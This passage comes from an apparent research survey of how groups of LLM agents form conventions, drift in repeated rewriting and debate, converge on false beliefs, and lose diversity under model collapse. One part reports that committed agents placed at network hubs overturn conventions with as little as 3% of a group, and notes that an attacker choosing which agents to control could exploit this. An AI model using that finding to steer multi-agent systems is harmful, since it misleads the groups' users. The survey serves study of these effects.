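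In a finite group, chance can move the starting point across the boundary. Suppose c = 0.4 and each agent's first choice is a fair coin toss. In a group of 10, the share of A falls below 0.4 in 17% of cases. In a group of 1,000, this happens in fewer than one in a billion cases. The same basins can therefore produce varied outcomes in small groups but almost always the same outcome in large ones.

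In the full equation, most combinations of model and word pair have either two stable consensus states or one stable and one unstable. According to Flint and colleagues, both consensus states are stable for GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", so the basins of attraction determine which word wins. For Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay", consensus on "straight" is unstable, which helps explain the reversal.

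Basins also help explain how many committed agents it takes to change a group's consensus. They have to push the group out of its current basin, which takes more agents when the boundary is farther away. The Llama-3.1 groups that abandoned Q without any committed agents started from an unstable consensus.

### From luck to certainty

Flint and colleagues simulated GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", with 100,000 runs that reached consensus at each of four group sizes. The probability that "African" won rose from 0.599 with 3 agents to 0.720 with 10, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000.

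These figures allow a rough comparison of two explanations. In Tanaka's model, noise competes with the preference throughout the run, and the exponent in his formula grows in proportion to N. If agents instead follow the majority, the winner depends mainly on an early lead. A chance lead, as a share of the group, shrinks as 1/√N, just as the share of heads in N coin tosses gets closer to half, so the preference's advantage over noise grows only as √N. The table shows what each explanation predicts when set to match the simulated value for 10 agents.

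| Agents | Simulated result | Noise throughout the run | Early lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.570 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 | above 0.999 | 0.967 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The early-lead explanation is closer at 100 agents. At 3 agents, both explanations are off by about the same amount, and at 1,000, both predictions round to 1.00. One word pair is too little evidence to choose between them, and Tanaka did not design his formula for a game with rewards. But the comparison suggests that the direction of his crossover holds more widely than its exact form.

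Flint and colleagues put the group size at which the outcome became certain at 2 for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", and at about 10,000 for QwQ-32B agents choosing between "Black" and "White". "Certain" here means that every simulated run ended with the same word. Even if 1,000 runs all agree, the other word could still have up to about a 0.3% chance of winning.

Large Llama groups never settled on one word for two pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more". For "less"/"more", both consensus states are unstable, so the group moves away from either one and keeps using both words. For "old"/"young", one consensus state is unstable and the other is on the border between stable and unstable.

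### How long agreement takes

Larger populations take longer to agree, but how much longer depends on whether neutral drift or coordination drives the outcome. Under neutral drift, Tanaka's model predicts that the number of population rounds needed to reach consensus grows in proportion to the population size N. When coordination drives the outcome, the most common time to consensus in simulations by Flint and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of N.

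Majority-following can explain why the typical time grows with the logarithm of group size. If chance creates the first lead, a group 100 times as large starts with a lead one tenth the size, as a share of the group. If agents then double the lead each round, the larger group needs 3.3 more rounds to make up the difference. In very large groups, the preference creates a bigger lead than chance does, and this lead, as a share of the group, no longer depends on group size. This fits the finding that the typical time levels off once the outcome is certain.

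Experiments with live groups provide some support for the slower growth. Ashery and colleagues found that groups of up to 200 Llama-3 agents needed about as many rounds as smaller ones. But measurements over a narrow range of sizes are hard to interpret. De Nobili and colleagues tested groups of 50 to 150 agents. Over that range, logarithmic growth in rounds would look like growth in interactions as N^1.23, while neutral drift would give N². The average exponents they found, from 1.28 to 1.61, lie between the two.

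Temperature can matter more than group size in this version of the naming game. At a temperature of 0.05, groups of 150 agents built on Microsoft's Phi-3 had not agreed on a word after 175,000 interactions, and each agent had more than 30 words on its list. At a temperature of 2, the lists shrank to about one word within 10,000 interactions. The listener model often did not confirm a word that was already on its list, and the long lists at low temperature made this worse.

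### What tests of small groups can miss

When three GPT-4o agents choose between "White" and "African", "African" wins about 60% of the time, and among 1,000 agents it wins every time. A developer who tests only three agents would need about 200 runs for an 80% chance of distinguishing the 60% rate from an even split, so after 20 runs the outcome would probably look random.

How developers group agents therefore affects the diversity of their output. A thousand separate groups of three would produce "African" about 600 times and "White" about 400 times. A single group of the same 3,000 agents would produce one answer, and would produce it again if the run were repeated.

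Tests with few agents can also predict the wrong winner. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and simulated groups reversed this preference only if they had at least six agents. Small tests also can't rule out a failure to agree, since only large Llama groups never settled on "old" or "young". But with QwQ-32B, a few small groups failed to agree on "husband" or "wife", while large groups reliably agreed. Testing at one group size is therefore not enough if the number of agents may change in use.

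The outcome also depends on what agents can see. Flint and colleagues cite related work in which each agent had information about the whole group, and groups above a certain size failed to agree. Larger groups therefore don't make the outcome more certain in every kind of interaction.

### What identical, fully mixed groups leave untested

Flint and colleagues used one model per group and allowed any two agents to meet. Passaro and colleagues used the same measured choice probabilities in their network simulations. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus on every network. In 40 of them, the same word usually won regardless of the network.

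Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In fully mixed groups choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with more. In networks where each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. The outcome became more predictable as groups grew in both settings, but the winning word differed. Results from fully mixed groups can therefore lead researchers to a confident but wrong prediction for a network.

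Sparse networks also allowed Llama groups to reach consensus with one of the two word pairs for which fully mixed groups had failed to do so. The agreement depended on the same neighbours meeting repeatedly. Reshuffling everyone's contacts before each interaction removes that history, even if each agent keeps the same number of contacts.

Network structure also affects how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on a network with a few highly connected agents, called hubs, and looked for the smallest minority that succeeded in at least half of the runs. The median was 3% of the group when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they occupied random positions and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. For most models, conventions were easier to overturn on networks than in fully mixed groups. Thresholds from fully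 mixed groups may therefore make a system look safer than it is, especially if an attacker can choose which agents to control.

Flint and colleagues did not test groups that combine several models, so it is unclear whether the group size needed for certainty would lie between those of the separate models. Their equation could in principle cover mixed groups if it tracked each model's memory states separately. Minegishi and colleagues found that the label of Claude Opus 5 agents usually beat that of Haiku 4.5 agents, which suggests that one model's choice can prevail over another's.

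The measured choices also depend on the prompt. The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2, although each agent meets many partners. An agent has more reason to copy its partner's last word if it expects to meet that partner again. Neither Ashery and colleagues nor Flint and colleagues report a version of the prompt that mentions the wider group.

Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Interaction still created preferences, which became stronger in larger groups, but it is not yet known whether reversal also occurs. Longer conversations are harder to study this way. A memory of five rounds with two words has 1,365 possible states, but a few sentences of free text have too many for researchers to measure the model's response to each one.

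## How small systematic changes add up over repeated exchanges

Researchers can study drift in free text by passing one text along a chain of models, each of which rewrites the previous model's version. A bias too small to notice in one rewrite can change the text greatly over fifty. Each model receives only one text, so it has no majority to follow. If texts in many chains still change in the same way, the change is systematic drift.

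### Why a chain of learners returns to its prior

The theory of such chains comes from the study of how languages change. In iterated learning, each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's examples, then uses it to produce examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out what the chain converges to if every learner uses Bayes' rule.

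Let h be a hypothesis, such as a language, and d a set of examples. The prior P(h) is the probability a learner gives to h before seeing any examples, and P(d|h) is the probability of producing d under h. After seeing d, the learner samples a hypothesis from the posterior,

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d),

where P(d) is the sum of P(d|h) P(h) over all hypotheses. Now suppose that one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. Its examples then have overall probabilities P(d), and the next learner picks h with probability

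Σ_d P(h|d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d|h) P(h) = P(h).

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to 1. So if one learner's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's is too. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period, then by a standard theorem its distribution approaches the prior from any starting point.

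Suppose each learner in a chain gives language A a prior probability of 0.6 and language B 0.4. Each hears one word from the previous speaker, which fits that speaker's language 90% of the time. A word that fits A raises the learner's probability for A to 0.93, and a word that fits B lowers it to 0.14. The learner then adopts a language at random according to these probabilities. If the first speaker uses B, the first learner adopts A with probability 0.22, the fifth with probability 0.54 and the tenth with probability 0.59. The probability rises towards the prior because the prior acts on every learner, while the starting language influences the chain only once. Individual chains keep switching between the languages, but the share of chains using each language settles.

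The proof assumes that all learners share one prior, know how examples are produced and sample from their posterior. Sampling makes a large difference. If learners in the example always choose the more probable language instead, each adopts whichever language its one word fits. Each learner then has a 10% chance of switching from the previous learner's language, whichever that is, so half of the chains end up with each language and the 60% prior has no effect. If the prior for A is 95%, one word is never enough to outweigh it, and every learner adopts A.

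A bias can build up even when learners do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites an experiment in which people learned relationships between two quantities from one another's answers. Within four generations, the answers settled on straight, rising lines, whatever the first person had seen. It also cites a 2019 study that found similar behaviour in learners that did not use Bayesian inference.

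### A chain built to fit the theorem

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, designed tasks that match these assumptions. In one, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. Software then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made a new prediction from that age. The software followed a known rule, so GPT-4 supplied only the inference. For each task they ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1.

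In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's probability of heads. Software used this estimate to produce the next ten flips. The chains started at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and moved towards 0 and 1, as chains of people do. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as a prior that favours extreme values, but the result is weak evidence for one because random drift would look much the same. If an agent simply repeats the frequency it has just seen, its estimates still vary by chance, and once a chain produces ten heads, it produces only heads from then on. For such an agent, the expected value of p(1 − p), where p is the estimate, falls by a tenth at each step, or by 72% over 12 steps.

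Zhu and Griffiths ran a more direct test with questions about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. They took the distribution at the end of the chains as GPT-4's prior and used it to predict GPT-4's answers to separate questions. For proteins that switch a gene on, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths of the effect as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72. The chains therefore recovered some information about GPT-4's expectations, though less than the theorem might suggest.

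Rephrasing a text fits the theorem even less well. The model is told to preserve the text itself, so it has no hidden rule to infer. Post-training and truncated sampling concentrate its output on likely wordings, which makes it more like the learner that always picks the most probable hypothesis. A rewrite can also drop information that later models cannot recover, such as a date, so the chain cannot move freely between all possible texts. The result may therefore depend on the starting text and need not match any prior.

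### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied rewriting without assuming that models have priors. They ran chains of 50 steps, each starting with a text written by a person. At every step, a fresh copy of the same model received only the previous output and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. For each combination of model and task, they ran five chains from each of 20 starting texts, for a total of 1,800 chains. Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity and length, and estimated its difficulty as the years of schooling a reader would need.

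An attractor is a kind of output towards which repeated processing tends from many starting points. To estimate one, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

final = I + s × initial.

If the same line describes a second chain that starts where the first one ended, repeated chains approach the attractor's position, I/(1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − s. With I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the position is 0.5 and the strength is 0.6. A text that starts at 0.9 ends the first chain at 0.66 and the second at about 0.56.

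All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies. A strength of 1 means only that the starting value no longer predicts the final one, so the chains may still end far apart. For example, positivity split into two clusters in both Llama models, and an attractor estimated from a straight line can fall between them, where few texts end up.

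Requests to continue a text produced the strongest attraction, and requests to rephrase it the weakest. An additional experiment that changed only how much freedom the instruction allowed showed the same pattern. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and quickly fell to almost zero. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral.

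Testing a model once can therefore give a misleading picture of what a chain will produce. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but much more toxic after nine. In many conditions, a property's distribution late in the chain differed significantly from its distribution after the first step, although this was less common when the task was rephrasing.

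In tests with Llama 3 8B, raising the temperature strengthened the attractors when the model rephrased text or took inspiration from it, and made little difference when it continued text. More randomness can weaken the text's connection to its starting point, so the model's own tendencies have more influence. Training also affected the attractors, which were at shorter lengths and greater difficulty in the instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral and Llama 3 70B than in their base versions.

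### Paraphrases that alternate

A chain can also settle into a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The models tended to switch between two wordings rather than produce ever more varied ones. In one example, GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of a sentence about the US Senate alternated between describing the filibuster as a "safeguard" and as a "protection", with matching changes elsewhere.

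Wang and colleagues measured similarity by counting the edits needed to turn one text into another, scaled so that identical texts score 1. Texts two steps apart had an average similarity of 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. They were also more alike than neighbouring texts, which is the evidence for a cycle. The similarity scores alone do not show one, because a text that had stopped changing would score even higher.

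The cycle makes sense because if B is a paraphrase of A, then A is also a paraphrase of B. The instruction forbids repeating B, and A is a likely alternative that the model has already favoured once. When the researchers also showed the model the previous text and asked for something different from both, it cycled through three wordings. Such cycles are close to a case that the iterated-learning theorem excludes, in which two languages always replace each other. In that case, the language after n learners depends on the first language and on whether n is odd or even, so the chain never settles.

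Neither alternating between four models nor choosing among four prompts at random broke the cycle. A more elaborate prompt with instructions to vary the grammar reduced the two-step similarity from 0.80 to 0.67. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each step had little effect, while swapping words had a larger effect.

Part of the regularity came from the experiment's design. At each step, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one, which favours familiar wording. When they passed on a random candidate instead, the cycle weakened. Ordinary use is closer to the random version, because each request gets one sampled answer.

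Paraphrase cycles and telephone-game attractors are compatible, because two wordings can alternate indefinitely while the text's length, tone and difficulty stay almost constant. Measuring those properties would then show a stable endpoint, while comparing the wording would show a cycle.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

In a conversation, each model sees the whole exchange, so earlier messages can keep influencing later ones. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Each debate paired either two copies of one model or two different models. To compare the debates, they embedded each message and subtracted the average embedding for its topic.

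Conversations between copies of the same model began in a similar region of the embedding space and then separated by model. Ko and Geiping support this with a score that divides the mean squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own final messages. This score can never fall below 1, and identical models score 2. For example, if two models each end at the points −1 and 1, the spread is 1 and the mean squared distance between the two sets is 2. The models' scores against their nearest neighbours ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight were below 2.

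The repeated runs are better evidence because, in selected settings, three runs with different random seeds ended in similar regions. Trajectories also separated by model when neither agent had a side to defend, so the debate roles alone do not explain the pattern.

When different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself. The effect ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which moved slightly apart. Models also differed in how far they moved towards their partners. Measured along the line between the two models' usual endpoints, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way on average and Claude Haiku 27%. These percentages are too high because the calculation uses the same noisy endpoint as the start of the movement and as one end of the line, so the ranking is more reliable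 than the values.

Ratings by a language model judge showed matching changes in style. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more often too. On opinions, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions, while Grok kept a strongly supportive one. Models that talk in similar ways may therefore still express different opinions.

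The best-known conversational attractor is the "spiritual bliss" attractor, which Anthropic named and reported in 2025. Ko and Geiping write that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with very few words. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), the copies had only a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact. This fits the telephone-game result that freer tasks produce stronger attraction.

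The writer Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than its partner, so a small bias grows with every turn. This would be systematic drift, but Ko and Geiping describe the phenomenon as poorly understood.

Similar endings occur in models from other companies. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), dialogues by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic stages within the first half and stayed there. The judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to assign each dialogue to one of six stages derived from earlier descriptions of the phenomenon. These fixed stages make models easy to compare, but they may lead the judge to assign the expected sequence to dialogues that only partly resemble it.

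### Averaging models of belief

Beliefs are easier to track than style because an agent can express one as a number. The standard mathematical model of belief in groups comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. At each step, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and those of its neighbours:

x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j W_ij x_j(t).

Here x_j(t) is agent j's opinion at time t, and W_ij is the weight that agent i gives it. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If two agents hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other at each step, their opinions become 0.35 and 0.65, then 0.425 and 0.575. They approach 0.5, the average of their starting opinions.

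Dhayalkar examines three assumptions behind this result. The first is that an agent's new opinion stays between the ones it has seen, so the range of opinions in the group can never grow. The second is that the group's mean stays the same, so the starting opinions determine the final one. The third is that influence depends only on who is connected to whom, not on how a message is worded. The second assumption is the most restrictive because it requires every agent to have the same total influence. Otherwise, DeGroot's model preserves a weighted mean.

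### How eight models revised their beliefs

Dhayalkar tested these assumptions on openly available models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using 15 true claims, 15 common myths and 15 claims with no settled answer. For each measurement, he inserted an earlier confidence estimate into the chat as if the model had given it. The model then received a peer's estimate and gave an updated one. He combined seven earlier answers with seven peer estimates, from 5% to 95%, and phrased the peer's message in four ways. Measurements without a peer served as a control.

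To avoid sampling noise, he computed each answer as the average of all two-digit numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The table shows how often the answer fell outside the range between the two opinions and how often it moved away from the peer's opinion. Drift is the average change in a pair's mean opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under DeGroot averaging with equal influence, all four measurements would be zero.

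| Model | Outside the range | Away from the peer | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Simulated groups mostly believe false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 | Yes |
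| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 | No |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 | No |

The percentages overstate how often models react against a peer. In one seventh of the combinations, the earlier answer and the peer's estimate are equal, so any change falls outside the range between them. A model may also abandon the earlier answer that Dhayalkar wrote for it. Suppose that answer gives 50% confidence that goldfish have a three-second memory, a peer says 95%, and the model then answers 20%. This counts as moving away from the peer, but the model might have given the same answer without seeing the peer's.

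For the range test, Dhayalkar also did a second count that included only updates that went against the model's drift in the control condition, which lowered the rates to between 3.7% and 38.0%. The figures for moving away from a peer have no such correction.

He also ran 640 groups of 12 live agents for eight rounds, with 80 groups per model. Depending on the model, the range of opinions grew in 5.9% to 25.6% of rounds, which could not happen if agents only averaged opinions. This supports the finding that updated opinions fall outside the existing range, but it does not show whether peers or the models' own knowledge moved them there.

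Simple averaging also predicted individual updates less well than a rule fitted to each model's measurements, with errors 1.28 to 4.05 times as large. The comparison favours the fitted rule because the averaging model always gave the peer a weight of one half. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) tests classical models more fairly by fitting their parameters to discussions among agents built on six language models. In some versions of the classical models, agents hold on to their initial views or share a common drift. How far agents moved from their assigned positions depended on the language model used, which agrees with Dhayalkar's results.

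### What a constant push would do

Dhayalkar explains the final beliefs with a simple equation. If each round adds the same amount b to the group's mean m, then after T rounds

m(T) = m(0) + Tb,

until the mean reaches 0 or 1. A group that starts at 0.30 and gains 0.02 per round reaches 0.50 after 10 rounds and 1 after 35. With half the push, it needs 70 rounds. The starting belief affects only how long this takes.

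This conclusion depends on the push staying constant. If the push is instead a tenth of the distance from the current mean to 0.50, a group at 0.30 still gains 0.02 in the first round, but its gains then shrink, and it reaches only about 0.495 after 35 rounds. Measuring a single round therefore cannot show whether the group will end up undecided, near 0.50, or certain, at 1.00.

The two smallest Qwen models come closest to showing a constant shift. Their belief in true and false claims rose by similar amounts, so the rise cannot reflect knowledge of the facts. This is agreement drift, a shift towards the agreeing end of a scale whatever the statement means. Dhayalkar asked only how confident the model was that a claim was true, so a model that tends to give high numbers would look the same as one that tends to agree.

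*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift* scores agents on a set of statements, some of which are reversed to express the opposite view. An agent that agrees equally with all of them gets a neutral score of zero, so the reversed statements can help separate a tendency to agree from an actual opinion.

### Groups that came to believe false claims

To study large groups, Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, using the fitted rule in place of the language model. For four of the eight models, the simulated groups usually ended up believing the false claims. This happened in 83% of runs on those claims for Qwen2.5 7B and 88% for Gemma 3 4B. Live groups of 12 agents gave similar results, with average final beliefs of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.79 for Gemma.

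These two models are a problem for the constant-push explanation because their average drift on false claims was slightly negative. A constant push of −0.025 would take a Qwen2.5 7B group from 0.50 to zero in 20 rounds, but the model's groups became more confident instead. The sign of the average drift predicted the outcome for the other six models, but the effect is least certain where the average is close to zero.

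A group visits only some of the situations in the test grid, so its path can differ from the average. Suppose the push is −0.08 when the group's mean belief is below 0.40 and +0.03 when it is above. The average push over evenly spaced beliefs is −0.014, but a group that starts at 0.50 rises to certainty within 17 rounds. The boundary at 0.40 separates two basins of attraction, as in the naming game, and the side a group starts on cannot be determined from the average.

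The drift figures are also averages over 15 myths and four wordings, whereas the group experiments used only two of those myths: that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use 10% of their brains. The live groups used only neutral wording. Drift on those two claims may have been positive even if the average was not.

This limits the paper's practical advice. Dhayalkar suggests that developers measure a model's drift on known false claims in pairs before they use it in a group. An average over the whole grid would have been falsely reassuring for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Developers would have to measure drift at the beliefs a group is likely to hold, with the claims and wording the group will use.

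The wording of peers' messages can have a large effect on the outcome, even when the network and starting opinions are fixed. In otherwise identical simulations, the final mean for Qwen2.5 3B was 0.30 when peers sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.48 with confident messages and 0.76 with neutral ones. These means combine true, false and uncertain claims, so they do not show how often each wording led to false beliefs.

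Groups can also reach false agreement without drifting in a fixed direction. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), agents answered questions and then debated them. When the initial majority was wrong, all agents ended up giving that wrong answer after debate 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama models. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. Debate raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 88.0% to 89.2% for Qwen and from 77.3% to 77.8% for Llama. It mainly strengthened whatever the majority already believed, right or wrong, which resembles majority-following more than a constant push towards belief.

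Neither a model's size nor its family determines whether groups of it accept false claims. Groups of Qwen2.5 3B rejected the myths, while groups of the larger 7B version accepted them. Frontier models, which are much larger, have not been tested with this method, and their developers often do not release the full token probabilities it requires.

### Network shape and stubborn agents

Dhayalkar's simulations covered 27 networks with very different numbers of connections, and connectivity alone explained none of the variation in the final mean. In the live groups, which formed rings, stars and other networks, a given model's final belief in false claims varied by at most 0.11 across networks, but final belief differed by as much as 0.82 between models.

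He concludes that classical theory fails because its main measure of connectivity does not predict the final mean. But when averaging preserves the mean, as in the classical model, every connected network ends at the group's starting mean, and connectivity affects only how quickly it gets there. The lack of a network effect on the final mean is therefore consistent with the classical model, although the shifts in the mean contradict it.

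Other measurements do show effects of the network. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) distinguishes agreement between neighbours from agreement across the whole group, since neighbours can agree while distant parts of the network hold different views. It also cites a study by Yazici and colleagues in which network structure was related to how fast opinions converged early on, although the final opinions differed from what DeGroot's model predicts. A network may therefore influence how fast and how widely agents agree, even if it hardly changes their average belief.

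Stubborn agents also had little influence on the average belief. Dhayalkar fixed up to 10% of the simulated agents at a belief of 0.95, which moved the final mean by at most 0.15. In the naming game, however, small committed minorities could sometimes overturn a convention. A model's knowledge of a factual claim may keep bringing its belief back toward what it knows, but names have no right answer.

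The stubborn agents reduced how often groups reached consensus. For Qwen2.5 3B, the rate fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. Dhayalkar interprets this as fragmentation, but part of the drop may be explained by his definition of consensus, which requires the standard deviation of beliefs to be below 0.12. If 10% of agents stay at 0.95 and everyone else agrees on 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.255. Such a group fails the test unless the calculation leaves out the stubborn agents.

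### Adding specialist models

All of Dhayalkar's groups consisted of copies of one model. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) also tested mixed groups, using a simulation framework called CoevolveSim. In each round, language model agents saw a summary of their neighbours' beliefs about a medical statement and updated their own. The researchers ran 1,280 simulations with 20 statements and two network structures. They also varied whether agents had assigned social roles and whether some were specialists, meaning models with additional training in the subject.

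Network structure and assigned roles changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had little effect on the group's consensus. This result agrees with Dhayalkar's finding about average beliefs, though it comes from a different subject area and from live language models. But adding specialists more than doubled the shift in consensus, and some agents consistently had more influence than others.

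Savcisens and colleagues also needed a more complex description for the mixed groups. For groups of general-purpose models, they could reproduce the collective outcome with simple equations in which agents tend to keep their current beliefs. For groups that included specialists, they had to add the mix of beliefs in the population to reproduce the consensus, and each agent's identity to predict how its beliefs would change.

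## What happens when models are trained on each other's outputs

Model-written text can also change a later model's weights if developers train that model on it. This is slower than exchanging messages because each step takes a full training run.

### What resampling removes

Consider a model that only learns how often each option occurs. It sees n samples of the previous model's output and sets each option's probability to its share of the sample. Let H be the probability that two independent draws from a model differ. This is 1 − U, where U is the sum of the squared shares. Sampling inflates U by (1 − U)/n on average. For a researcher this is only a measurement error, but here the next model adopts the sample's shares as its own probabilities, so the error becomes real:

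expected new H = 1 − U − (1 − U)/n = (1 − 1/n)H.

After t generations, the expected value of H is (1 − 1/n)^t times its original value. With n = 100, expected H shrinks by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations.

Rare options disappear much sooner. An option with probability p is missing from all n samples with probability (1 − p)^n. With n = 100, this is 37% for an option with a probability of 1%, and 0.003% for one with a probability of 10%. A missing option gets a probability of zero and can't return. H changes little when rare options are lost. Suppose one option has a probability of 50% and fifty others have 1% each. The first resampling removes about 18 of the fifty on average, but H falls only from 0.745 to 0.738.

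This is random drift again, in a version that Blythe and McKane describe as the Wright-Fisher model. It replaces the whole population at once instead of one member at a time. As in the copying game, each option's chance of being the last one left equals its starting probability.

### The first experiments on model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues describe model collapse as a process in which training on generated data degrades each new generation of models (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, *Nature*, 2024). Rare content disappears first, and eventually the output barely resembles the original data.

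Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then read each 64-token block of the original text and wrote the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, which the researchers used to train the next model, and so on. They repeated the experiment five times.

They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the original articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised it again, although the models still learned part of the task. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that perplexity in a 2023 version of the experiment eventually levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models produced more text to which the first model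 assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced.

When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly. But they also trained these models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping original data.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which favours common wording because it looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. But they also kept using the original articles as prompts, which probably slowed the loss of diversity.

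### How much of the loss is random drift

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) removed both complications by sampling at a temperature of 1 without human-written prompts. Le also compared the results with a prediction based on random drift alone. The first models tested were simple ones that choose each word based on the previous two, and each learned from 30,000 tokens. The table shows the results for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* after 12 generations. Rare words are those outside the 1,000 most common.

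| Training text in each generation | Rare words kept | Predicted from drift | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% | 20% | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 49% | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 86% | 1.3 |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | not tested | 1.3 |

The agreement is very close, but these models are designed to reproduce word frequencies, so it is weak evidence about modern ones. The prediction failed for OPT-125m trained only on generated text, which kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations instead of the predicted 33%. Le suggests that the pretrained weights kept supplying rare words because each generation started again from those weights.

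Imperfect fitting can slow or speed up the loss of variety. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) found that small networks trained to generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, which slowed the loss but also preserved spurious items. An image model instead concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than drift predicts.

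Filtering the generated text also affects how many rare words survive. When Le filtered text by how likely it looked compared with a separate set of human-written sentences, only 2% of the rare words survived. Keeping a random half of the output preserved 20%, the same as using no filter. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56%, but the text got worse, with perplexity rising 12.3-fold.

Preference training can also make common answers more common with each generation. Suppose each round of training raises all probabilities to the power 1.1 and rescales them. With only two possible answers, one that starts at 60% reaches 74% after ten generations and 94% after twenty. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) notes that the instability from resampling is a finite-sample effect. A larger corpus therefore reduces random drift but would not stop this concentration.

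### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared training each generation of models only on new data with training it on the new data plus everything collected so far. They used language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Test error rose from generation to generation for every model when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated.

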